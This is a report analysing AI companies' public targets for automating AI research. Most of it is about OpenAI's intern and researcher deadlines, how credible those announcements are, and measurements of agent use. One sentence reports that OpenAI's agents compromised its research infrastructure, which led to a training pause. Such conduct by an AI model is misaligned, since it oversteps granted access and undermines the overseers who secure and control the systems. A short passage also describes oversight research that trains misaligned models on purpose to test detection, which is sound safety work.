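# AI companies' public targets for automating AI research, and what they signal to rivals and investors

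## What it means to automate AI research, and what counts as a target

Automating AI research means giving AI systems the work that people do to improve AI systems: choosing what to try, writing the code, running experiments and interpreting the results. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) include everything from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every stage.

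Since 2025 the leading AI companies have said publicly how far along that range they expect to get, and when. OpenAI set target dates of September 2026 for an automated research intern and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. Anthropic has published forecasts and measurements, and Meta has founded a laboratory for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every domain. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicted in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was "a few years away". In *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found that evidence on the automation of AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by the companies.

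### How a frontier model gets better

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. Developers can build a better one by using more computing power ("compute") in training, collecting better data, or finding methods that get more out of the same compute. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better methods cut the training time needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Finding such methods takes many experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

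The research institute Epoch AI has tried to write down everything this work consists of. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) takes its name from a US database that breaks occupations into tasks, and it divides the research cycle into six phases with more than sixty tasks between them. One task from each gives the flavour:

1. Decide: judge whether a new recipe for refining a trained model deserves a trial at full scale.
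2. Design: turn a hunch that some technique will improve performance into an experiment that could prove it wrong.
3. Build: write the practice environments in which a model learns by trial and error.
4. Run: watch a training run in progress, notice that it has gone wrong and bring it back to health.
5. Analyze: work out why a model scored poorly on a benchmark, a standard test of ability.
6. Communicate: write the memo from which colleagues will choose the next experiment.

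Epoch AI scores each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. At 3, AI does large chunks under close direction. Epoch AI calls the scores subjective, but other evidence also points to uneven progress. The team that built ZGCM-1, an open model for mathematics and search, graded its own work on a similar five-level scale in *ZGCM-1* (2026). It rated running experiments and deploying the model at level 4, where AI plans and carries out the work within limits that people set. It rated designing the architecture and learning algorithm at level 2, where people specify the procedure and handle the exceptions.

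That split matters for interpreting the companies' statements because the phases take different amounts of time. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, a small study from 2024, researchers said that forming hypotheses is quick and implementation is slow, but that both are crucial. A company could therefore automate most of its researchers' hours and still depend on people to decide which hypotheses are worth testing.

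### Recursive self-improvement

Most of these statements rest on the idea of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones. In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than a human would "unquestionably" bring on an "intelligence explosion". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses the term more strictly, for a system that can design and develop its own successor with no human involved. Anthropic adds that no such system exists yet and that none is inevitable. A company that reports "progress toward RSI" may therefore mean a good coding assistant or the end of human research, and readers can't tell which from the phrase alone.

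AI help does not make progress speed up by itself, since each discovery tends to make the next one harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the loop has to be. Take the stock of good methods and raise it by 1%, with the number of people and chips fixed. If the rate of new discoveries then rises by more than 1%, progress accelerates on its own; if it rises by less, growth slows. Two effects add up to that response, and the condition for acceleration is

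a + b × c > 1

Here a is the direct effect of existing methods on new discoveries, b is the effect of more capable AI on discoveries, and c is the effect of better methods on AI capability. Each is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another.

Using the estimates they could find, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop can sustain itself only if a one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capability makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9%, which is too low, though the loop appears to be strengthening. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor.) The 9% is uncertain because it relies on engineers' reports of their own speed-up, and METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do,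 has found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

A company has reason to prize automated AI research above any single product, because a system that does research could improve every later model the company makes, whereas a product earns money only in its own market. Automation might also hold down development costs. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* gives the soaring cost of new models as a reason for researchers' interest in recursive self-improvement (RSI). Better models also bring in revenue, which buys chips to train still better models, a loop that Cunningham and colleagues regard as plainly under way inside individual firms. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push developers to automate as fast as they can, even those who dislike the consequences. They also note that a company may hold its best model back from customers for longer if that model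 speeds up its own research.

Automating AI research could still bring smaller gains than hoped. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI becomes very good at tuning algorithms but little better at the work customers pay for. The companies also see drawbacks to speed. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement (RSI) safely.

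### What automating part of the work buys

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, and agents can do 60 of those hours' work ten times faster. The 60 hours shrink to 6. The other 40 stay as they were, so the project now takes 46 hours, and 100 divided by 46 is about 2.2. If agents speed up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole project goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster, which in this case is 1/(0.4 + 0.06).

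Making the agents faster adds little, because even infinitely fast agents would leave the 40 hours untouched, for a gain of 2.5 times. Increasing their share of the work helps much more. If they did 90% of it at the same tenfold speed, the gain would be about 5.3 times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into it when Claude began to produce far more code and human review of that code became the new bottleneck.

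A gain of 2.2 times is limited, but it would still fit a year's progress into about five and a half months. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

This calculation is only a first approximation, and it can err in both directions. The most obvious problem is compute, because agents can write the code for ten times as many experiments, but the experiments still need chips. If 20 of the 60 hours were spent waiting for machines, agents speed up only 40, and the gain drops to about 1.6 times. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* offers a guess, labelled as rough, that a threefold speed-up of AI R&D labour would also make overall progress about 1.6 times faster. The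 two figures match by coincidence, and nobody has a firm number. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well labour can substitute for experimental compute was inconclusive.

Automation can also make some work unnecessary, which increases the gain. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may not need summary memos if they can share results with each other in other ways. Removing 10 hours of such work from the slow 40 raises the gain from 2.2 to 2.8 times.

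New work is a bigger problem for this calculation, which assumes a fixed set of tasks. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for one class of software error at Anthropic, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic lists it among the work that would not otherwise have happened, so the fixes, though useful, did not save four years of research. Toner and colleagues describe the opposite case, an "expanding pie" in which further progress needs some new human contribution each time AI takes over a task. Research may then move very quickly while people remain central to it.

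People mainly disagree about how large the 40% will be in two years. Those who expect fast progress think agents will take on the remaining tasks next, while those who expect a plateau think agents first took the tasks that people can easily specify and check, and that the rest differ in kind. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle this in advance, since each side can explain away the other's evidence.

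### Four kinds of declaration

Public statements about automated research come in four kinds, and a reader who confuses them will misjudge what the speaker has put at stake.

| Kind | What the speaker is saying | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | We are working to reach this, usually by a date | OpenAI: an automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
| Forecast | We expect this to happen, whoever brings it about | Anthropic: in 2027, AI systems could be capable of tasks that take a person weeks |
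| Threshold | If our models can do this, our safety policy requires stronger safeguards | OpenAI: early signs of "critical" hacking ability in its Astra model led to tighter security for that model in August 2026 |
| Progress report | This is how much of our work AI already does | Anthropic: Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, as of May 2026 |

The threshold in the table concerns hacking, but the same if-then form serves for automated research.

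In practice, these kinds of statement can be hard to tell apart. Chan and colleagues write that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "expects to have" an automated researcher by 2028, which sounds like a forecast, while Toner and colleagues treat the same plan as a goal that OpenAI announced. The difference matters if the date passes without result, because a company that misses a target has failed at something it set out to do, while one that misses a forecast has only guessed wrong, as others have. One document can also contain several kinds of statement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) combines a progress report with a restated target and an account of how a safety threshold delayed some of the company's own work.

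### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making, whether it is true or false. A costly signal is an act or statement that people would avoid if they did not believe it, because they would lose too much. If a builder says he always finishes on time, that is cheap talk. If he signs a contract that cuts his fee for every late week, he sends a costly signal, because a builder who expected to run late would not sign.

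The distinction matters most when the speaker gains by being believed. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* explains that a person cannot credibly convey private information if others know she has an incentive to bluff. AI companies have such an incentive. Cunningham and colleagues observe that investors' expectations fund the companies' budgets more than current revenue does, so a company that sounds close to automating research may raise money more easily whether or not it is close.

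Theorists of international relations name two classic ways to make a signal credible. One is to sink costs by spending money that nobody can recover. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. But chips also serve paying customers, so the spending is better evidence that Anthropic believes in demand for AI than that it believes in automated researchers. The other way is to tie one's hands with a promise that harms the speaker later if the speaker breaks it. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, written with governments in mind, lists the possible harm as political, reputational or monetary. A dated public target ties a company's hands only to the extent that outsiders can tell when the company has missed it. Economists have built formal models of how rivals respond to such announcements, but five plain questions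 already help a lot in judging a target.

### Five questions to ask of any declaration

1. What is promised? "Automated" can mean a 3 on Epoch AI's scale or a 5, and an intern who carries out a defined task is a long way from a researcher who picks the problem.
2. By when? "By March 2028" can fail on a known day. "A few years away" can slide for a long time before anyone has to call it wrong.
3. How will anyone test it? Epoch AI tried six models on its own real work tasks in November 2026, and none met its standard for an employee, including the two models that led its capability index. A company that may pick its test after the fact has a much easier target.
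4. Who judges? Usually the speaker does. OpenAI declared its intern target met "according to our measurements", and when Anthropic reports how often Claude's coding sessions succeed, another copy of Claude has done the grading.
5. What would a miss cost the speaker? The price might be embarrassment, a harder round of fundraising or the departure of researchers who joined for the goal. It falls towards nothing if the wording is loose enough for the company to announce success anyway.

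## OpenAI's dates: a research intern by September 2026, an AI researcher by March 2028

Two years before it announced these dates, OpenAI set another deadline that depended on an automated researcher. On 5 July 2023 it launched Superalignment, a programme to work out within four years how to align superintelligent AI, meaning how to get it to do what people intend. OpenAI argued in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that existing methods relied on people to supervise the AI, and that people wouldn't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are.

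OpenAI's Superalignment programme planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it on vast amounts of compute to align more capable systems step by step. Jan Leike led the programme with Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time. In the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the host summed up the plan as building a trustworthy researcher and using it to solve the rest of the alignment problem.

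The team had a three-part method for making sure it could trust this researcher. Other AI systems would help grade tasks that were too hard for people to grade. The team would then automatically search the trained model for bad behaviour and signs of trouble in its inner workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some models to be misaligned and check whether its techniques caught them.

The announcement contained two commitments that outsiders could in principle hold OpenAI to. One was a four-year deadline, which would fall in July 2027, and the other was to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over that time. In a footnote, OpenAI said that success would require evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community. The company added that it was "not guaranteed to succeed".

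### How Superalignment ended

The programme lasted ten months. In May 2024 Sutskever left, Leike resigned within days, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, wrote that the team's work would go into OpenAI's broader research. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, wrote that about 25 staff remained. OpenAI presented the change as integration. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that idea seriously but granted that critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

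It is less certain what happened to the promised compute, because most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources. Half a dozen told Kahn that the team never came close to 20%. They said OpenAI reassessed compute budgets every quarter, and managers routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips between reviews. Leike wrote under his own name that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", but he gave no percentage. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Tech Brew later cited a New Yorker figure of around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

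Even with full access to OpenAI's accounts, an outsider might have struggled to show that OpenAI had broken its promise. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, a team that received 1–2% in its first year was on schedule. The 20% also applied only to the compute secured by July 2023, so if OpenAI's total later doubled, the promised amount would be 10% of the new total.

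The team produced research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. OpenAI had been losing safety staff before it disbanded the team. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Kahn counted at least six safety researchers who had left in the preceding months. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he quit because he had gradually lost trust in the leadership. Still, 17 months after disbanding the team, OpenAI announced a broader target of the same kind.

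### The livestream of 28 October 2025

On 28 October OpenAI (2025) streamed an hour-long presentation by Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. OpenAI announced a new corporate structure the same day, and Altman also disclosed about $1.4 trillion in infrastructure commitments.

Before giving the research targets, Pachocki said that one good way to measure AI progress is by how long the tasks a model can do would take a person. He put current models at about five hours, citing their ability to match the best human competitors in contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming competition. He expected the figure to keep rising quickly, partly through better algorithms and partly because models could use far more computation on each problem. He thought it would be reasonable to use entire data centres for something as important as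 a scientific breakthrough.

Pachocki then applied this to OpenAI's own work. By September 2026 the company planned to have "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers", using a significant amount of compute. By March 2028 it wanted "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", which he also called "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher". He said OpenAI already used these internal goals for planning, but he said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them".

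Altman hedged more heavily. He told viewers, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before," but thought it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He wrote on X that the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used for AI, and that OpenAI "may totally fail at this goal".

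These remarks combine a target and a forecast, two of the kinds of declaration set out earlier. March 2028 is the target, and "plausible" is a weak forecast of meeting it. A company can sensibly aim for a date it has only a moderate chance of meeting. Someone who took the livestream as a prediction that OpenAI would have an automated researcher in March 2028 would be overstating what either man said.

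Altman said he published the goals in the public interest. He opened the stream by promising an "unusual level of transparency" about research goals, and on X he justified it by the technology's extraordinary potential impact. He could also have wanted to impress investors.

### A researcher instead of a definition of AGI

Later in the stream, an anonymous viewer asked when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Pachocki answered that people would probably look back on these years as the transition. He said that milestones such as beating people at chess, then at Go, then handling ordinary language and mathematics had arrived closer and closer together, and that he now treated such milestones as rough signs of how many years remained.

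Altman called the term AGI "hugely overloaded". He thought it was more useful to set a goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 "and define what that means" than to seek a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone.

His preference is sensible. People already do research, so observers can compare the AI's work with theirs, and with a target month, they know when to check whether the goal has been reached. But neither man defined "researcher" that day. "True" and "legitimate" only rule out a weak imitation, so much of the old argument about what qualifies as AGI could be repeated over what qualifies as a researcher.

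OpenAI's separate predictions about discoveries have the same problem. In the livestream, Altman said it was plausible that models would make small discoveries in 2026 and medium or larger ones by 2028. OpenAI was firmer in writing, saying it was "pretty confident" of more significant discoveries from 2028 onwards, while acknowledging it could be wrong. Even a major discovery in 2028 wouldn't show that OpenAI had reached its research target, because the AI might have done only part of the research.

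### The five questions, put to the October targets

OpenAI described the researcher more clearly than the intern, though neither description was precise. The October description of the intern relied on the word "accelerate", but a good coding assistant also accelerates researchers. Pachocki didn't say how long the tasks an intern should handle would be. The researcher had to deliver whole projects autonomously, which suggests a level near 5 on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. But he didn't say how large a project had to be, how often the system had to succeed, or whether it had to choose the question as well as answer it.

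The dates are the strongest part of the announcement. OpenAI gave itself 11 months for the intern and 29 for the researcher, and named the month in each case. If the researcher doesn't exist by April 2028, OpenAI will have missed its target. The earlier date also served as a checkpoint, because a clear miss in September 2026 would have given outsiders 18 months' warning that the researcher might also be late.

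OpenAI gave no test for whether it had met these targets. Pachocki could have based one on time horizons, for example by requiring the AI researcher to complete half of a set of projects that take a skilled person a month, but he used time horizons only to explain the trend. His example of contest problems would also make a poor test, since a contest problem comes with a clear statement of what counts as a solution and a research project often doesn't.

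In 2023, OpenAI said it would need to convince a wider community of experts. It set no comparable standard in the livestream, which left it free to judge for itself whether it had met its targets, as it did in September 2026.

How much a missed target would hurt OpenAI is the hardest of the five to estimate. Altman and Pachocki limited the damage in advance by saying that they might be wrong, and OpenAI forfeits no money if it misses a date. But Altman called the automated researcher "the core thrust of our research program", so a failure would reflect on the company's main line of work. Leike's complaint about compute, made as he resigned, suggests that a broken promise can help drive away the people who cared most about it, but it doesn't show that losing them would deter OpenAI from making another. On balance, the October targets were closer to cheap talk than to a costly signal, and the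 named months were the main thing that could embarrass the company.

### What observers made of the dates

The day after the livestream, Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information asked in a headline how realistic the 2028 timeline was. She singled out Pachocki's "very specific prediction" and wrote that automated research had long been a "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. That goal, she wrote, helped explain why OpenAI had put so much effort into coding, which models need to run experiments.

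TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* said the plan sounded "easier said than done". The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* treated the announcement as OpenAI's first official timeline for AI research. That is true of AI research in general, but the Superalignment plan had already needed a roughly human-level alignment researcher well before July 2027. The March 2028 date was a delay compared with that schedule, although the newer goal covered much more than alignment.

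Five months later, in an interview that The Decoder covered in March 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, said he trusted AI with experiments but not with the design of a complex system, where he would not yet "just let it take the reins". This doesn't show that the 2028 target is unrealistic, since he was describing the tools of March 2026 and the deadline was two years away. But the work he didn't yet trust AI to do is central to that target, because a researcher who delivers a large project has to make many of the design decisions, while an intern can carry out an experiment that someone else has designed.

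### How the wording of the March 2028 target changed

OpenAI has kept the date and the phrase "automated AI researcher", but it has changed how it describes the goal. The main sources after the livestream are Pachocki's interview with MIT Technology Review (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*), a company plan (Altman and Pachocki, 2026, *Built for broad benefit*), and the September 2026 report in which OpenAI declared its intern goal met.

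| When | Who | Words used |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pachocki, OpenAI livestream | "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher" |
| October 2025 | Altman, OpenAI livestream | "a legitimate AI researcher"; later, "a true automated AI researcher" |
| March 2026 | Pachocki, interviewed by Heaven | "a whole research lab in a data center" |
| June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki | "a significant fraction of our research being done by AI systems" |
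| September 2026 | OpenAI | an automated AI researcher "that can work under human supervision" |

In March 2026, OpenAI's target appeared to broaden. Heaven described a fully automated system that could tackle large, complex problems. The Decoder described many agents working together on problems in mathematics, physics, biology and chemistry, a much wider field than AI research. Pachocki also defined the intern more precisely, as a system to which you could delegate tasks that would take a person a few days.

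The June plan moved the March 2028 date from a goal to a forecast. Altman and Pachocki still listed an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, but they gave it no deadline in the plan. Instead, they described an "internal belief" that by March 2028 AI systems "may" be doing a significant fraction of the company's research, alongside its own researchers.

"A significant fraction" is also a much looser standard than "fully automated". Even if AI did 30% of the research work instantly, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speedup to about 1.4 times. At 90%, the limit would be 10 times. Both shares are significant, and Altman and Pachocki didn't say whether they would measure the fraction in hours, experiments, lines of code or something else.

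One reasonable defence of the June wording is that it adds a forecast about use and leaves the target unchanged. It describes how much of OpenAI's research AI might do, whereas the October wording describes what one system can do. An automated researcher could be fully autonomous on the projects it receives and still handle only a third of the lab's work, perhaps because it is expensive to run. The September report supports this reading, since OpenAI again connected March 2028 to "creating an automated AI researcher" and claimed strong progress towards that goal.

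The phrase "under human supervision" is harder to assess, because its meaning depends on which decisions the supervisors keep. A laboratory head supervises scientists who run their own projects, so a supervised system could still be autonomous, and Pachocki did not say in October that the system would work unsupervised. The June plan gave people the long-term role of "deciding what is worth doing" and stated that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want". Under that plan, people would still do much of Epoch AI's first phase, deciding what to work on.

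That is narrower than "fully automated", at least in what OpenAI says it wants. Some journalists kept describing the broader goal. In July 2026 The Information summarised it as AI with the skill of a full researcher, and in September Fortune (2026) explained it as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI moved further from that description in November, writing that its reports on research acceleration should not be read as "an intention to pursue full RSI".

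It is less clear whether the engineering plan also changed. The October phrases came from a live conversation and the later ones from edited documents, so some of the difference may be due to looser wording in speech. Unlike the conversation, the later documents were meant to reassure a public worried about losing control of AI. No published text shows that OpenAI dropped a capability it had intended to build.

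The change in wording affects whether OpenAI meets its target, though. If in March 2028 agents carry out half of OpenAI's research tasks, while people choose the projects, design the difficult parts and check the results, OpenAI would have met the June description and would have a fair case under the September one. It would have failed under the October description, because no system would be delivering larger projects autonomously.

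OpenAI's safety commitments also give it an acceptable reason to miss its dates. In the September report it promised to slow or stop development if it could not make its systems safe enough, and it had already paused some training that summer after its agents compromised its research infrastructure. If OpenAI has no automated researcher by March 2028, it may say that it held back for safety, and outsiders will need evidence of what its systems could do at the time to check that explanation.

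## OpenAI's claim to have met its first target

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026, in the month it had set as its target, that it had an automated research intern. In the same post, it defined the intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The post also included measurements of how OpenAI's staff use AI.

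Earlier descriptions had left the standard vague or set it higher. In October 2025 Pachocki asked only that interns "meaningfully accelerate" researchers. In March 2026 Heaven described an autonomous intern that could do a few days' work independently. In the September description, a person directed the work. "Independently" may have been the journalist's word, so the change doesn't prove that OpenAI dropped a requirement, and human interns work under direction too. But the change affects which evidence counts, because an intern under direction can still qualify if people often have to rescue it, which would disqualify one that has to work independently.

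The words "well-defined" also narrow the claim. Much of a researcher's skill lies in turning a vague suspicion into a question that an experiment can answer, and someone has already done that by the time the intern gets its task. In OpenAI's usage data, high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction of the text its coding agents produced, which fits this modest role.

### What 3.1 agent-workdays amount to

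Fortune and other outlets highlighted OpenAI's statement in the post that, by mid-August, its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the total hours people worked.

If 100 researchers each work eight hours, they work 800 hours in total. At a ratio of 3.1, their agents run for 2,480 hours that day, the equivalent of 310 eight-hour shifts. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautioned against reading this as 310 extra colleagues. Because agents can run through the night, about 103 of them running nonstop, or roughly one per researcher, would reach the same total.

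Running time also doesn't measure how much of the work was useful. An agent that spends six hours on a mistaken approach adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours fixing a real fault. OpenAI did not publish the fraction of results its researchers kept. If they kept the results of a third of those shifts, they would have about 103 useful ones a day, and if they kept a tenth, 31. Someone also has to review the results, which takes substantial work when agents run for nearly 25 hours per person per day.

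Similarly, the spending figures don't measure what OpenAI gets from its agents, because an agent that needs twice as much computation for the same job doubles the bill. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of agent time a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, which shows that researchers use agents constantly. OpenAI calculated both figures at the prices it charges outside customers, so its own costs were probably lower. It also counts as a "researcher" anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

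Use kept rising in October, when OpenAI put the median researcher's daily use at $2,400, up 62% from September, and the 90th percentile at $23,000. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), running time reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times the level in May. This figure isn't directly comparable with the August one, because OpenAI had switched from human workdays to calendar days. For people who work five days a week, it comes to about 8 agent-workdays per working day.

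OpenAI reported that its researchers were asking colleagues for less technical help. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts also fell in a main internal channel where researchers ask other teams for help, and OpenAI knew of no sign that the questions had moved to another channel run by people. This is better evidence of useful work than the running time because the researchers were only trying to get their experiments working, and they seem to have found that agents could help. However, troubleshooting is only one part of an intern's job.

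The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI noted that this rise coincided with the spread of Codex, its coding agent, but also that the company's computing power grew a great deal over the same period.

### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge, from researchers' sessions with agents, whether each task had succeeded. It sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths.

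OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. This is reasonable, since a grader has to know the answer, but it may favour the agents. It is quick to check whether a program runs, but it may take weeks to learn whether an analysis drew the right conclusion from an experiment. If agents do worse on work that is hard to judge, the published rates are too high for research as a whole.

Over the six months that OpenAI examined, people also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The figure doesn't distinguish minor help, such as correcting a file name, from rescuing the whole project.

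In the follow-up of 18 November, OpenAI estimated how often agents completed tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. In October, agents still failed or needed help on most tasks of either length.

Success rates also varied widely by type of work. OpenAI's summary gives three of the rates below, and the other two come from a Russian-language account of the report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

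| Kind of task | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering a technical question | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving, the systems that run a model for its users | 25% |

Udinmwen (2026) wrote in TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that agents fail at 75% of complex inference coding, a figure derived from their 25% success rate. That may be too harsh, because the 25% counts only unaided successes, and some of the other tasks may have succeeded with human help.

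These differences make the overall trend harder to interpret. As Infobae noted, OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. At the rates in the table, if researchers delegate 50 monitoring jobs and 50 inference-coding jobs, agents succeed at 52% of them. If researchers later delegate 80 monitoring jobs and 20 inference-coding jobs, the success rate rises to about 68%, although the agents are no better at either kind of job.

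Sorting tasks by length removes only some of this problem, because a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour coding job fall in the same band. The published rates could instead understate how much the agents improved if researchers gave them harder tasks as trust grew. OpenAI observed in September that researchers were delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often. To separate changes in the tasks from improvement in the agents, OpenAI would have to give old and new models the same set of tasks.

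### Tasks that take a few days

OpenAI's definition includes tasks of a few days, so the most direct evidence for the claim would be a success rate for tasks of that length. OpenAI didn't state one in the text of its September post, where the longest tasks it discussed took four to eight hours. The headline results in November also covered tasks of up to eight hours. A task of three working days takes 24 hours, three times that limit.

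The gap may have an innocent explanation. OpenAI's success chart omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, and researchers may not yet have delegated enough long tasks to reach those minimums. If so, there is also little evidence that the intern can do long tasks.

The October figures allow a rough guess at how often an agent would finish a three-day task unaided. If such a task is like three separate eight-hour tasks, each with a 35% chance of success, the agent would finish all three about 4% of the time. That is probably too pessimistic, since an agent that has understood the first part of a project is more likely to manage the second. Alternatively, success fell from 46% to 35%, or by about a quarter, when task length doubled from the shorter band to the longer one. If it fell by the same proportion with each of two further doublings, it would be about 20% for tasks of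 two to four working days.

Neither guess contradicts OpenAI's claim. The definition requires a system that "can" do such tasks, sets no success rate, and allows a person to direct the work, which should raise the rate above these figures. An agent that succeeds one time in five can still be valuable if attempts cost little and people can easily tell which ones worked. Five independent attempts would give about a 67% chance of at least one success. The published figures therefore make the claim plausible but don't prove it.

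### Whose ideas went into Astra

In November OpenAI also asked its researchers who had come up with the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed on 17 November. According to Infobae, the answers depended on which stage of development the researchers worked on.

Researchers on pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of data, credited people with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. AI models had helped to implement those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, these researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One said Codex had supplied key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on safety monitoring and on post-training, the later stage that refines a model's behaviour, credited people with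 all the ideas they named for both models.

The difference between the two models is weak evidence, because it rests on a few people's recollections of who thought of what, and scientists often disagree about credit even when all of them are human. The intern target also didn't require AI to have ideas. The March 2028 target comes closer to requiring this, so the answers about pretraining are an early sign worth following.

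Some researchers told OpenAI that agents lacked "research taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth testing, and produced sloppy work that people had to review closely before using it at scale. One researcher thought people were still better at choosing ideas but had no confidence that this would last long.

### Whether research has sped up

Even if OpenAI has built an AI research intern, it could make little difference to how fast the lab advances. In November, OpenAI tried to gauge this kind of effect by asking staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. OpenAI reported that the median answers were 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

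If a team of ten would give up four people to keep its agents, its members believe that six people with agents can do about as much as ten without them, so each of the six would be doing the work of about 1.7 people. The implied gain is probably smaller, because the last four people to join a team usually add less than the first six. By the same simple reasoning, being willing to give up 30% of compute implies that each remaining chip produces about 1.4 times as much. Nobody actually gave up colleagues or chips, and METR's difficulty in getting well-calibrated answers about speed-ups applies here too.

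Faster research should eventually produce better models. By OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capability index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the field since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, but the two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so the gap may mean little. Research done with agents in October will also take time to reach a finished model. Even so, any increase in the rate of progress is much smaller than an elevenfold rise in agents' running time. OpenAI said in September that it expected the overall pace of progress to lag behind its measures of agent use, because the work that agents can't do becomes the bottleneck.

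### GPT-6.2 Astra and the "High" level

OpenAI has a second, more formal standard for AI that helps with research. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company tests its models for a few dangerous abilities, including self-improvement, and requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a level called High and again at Critical. In the framework's April 2025 edition, a model reached High for self-improvement if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. Critical meant fully automated AI research.

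On 17 November, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the abilities and risks of two new models. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI called Astra the first High-rated model it had released externally.

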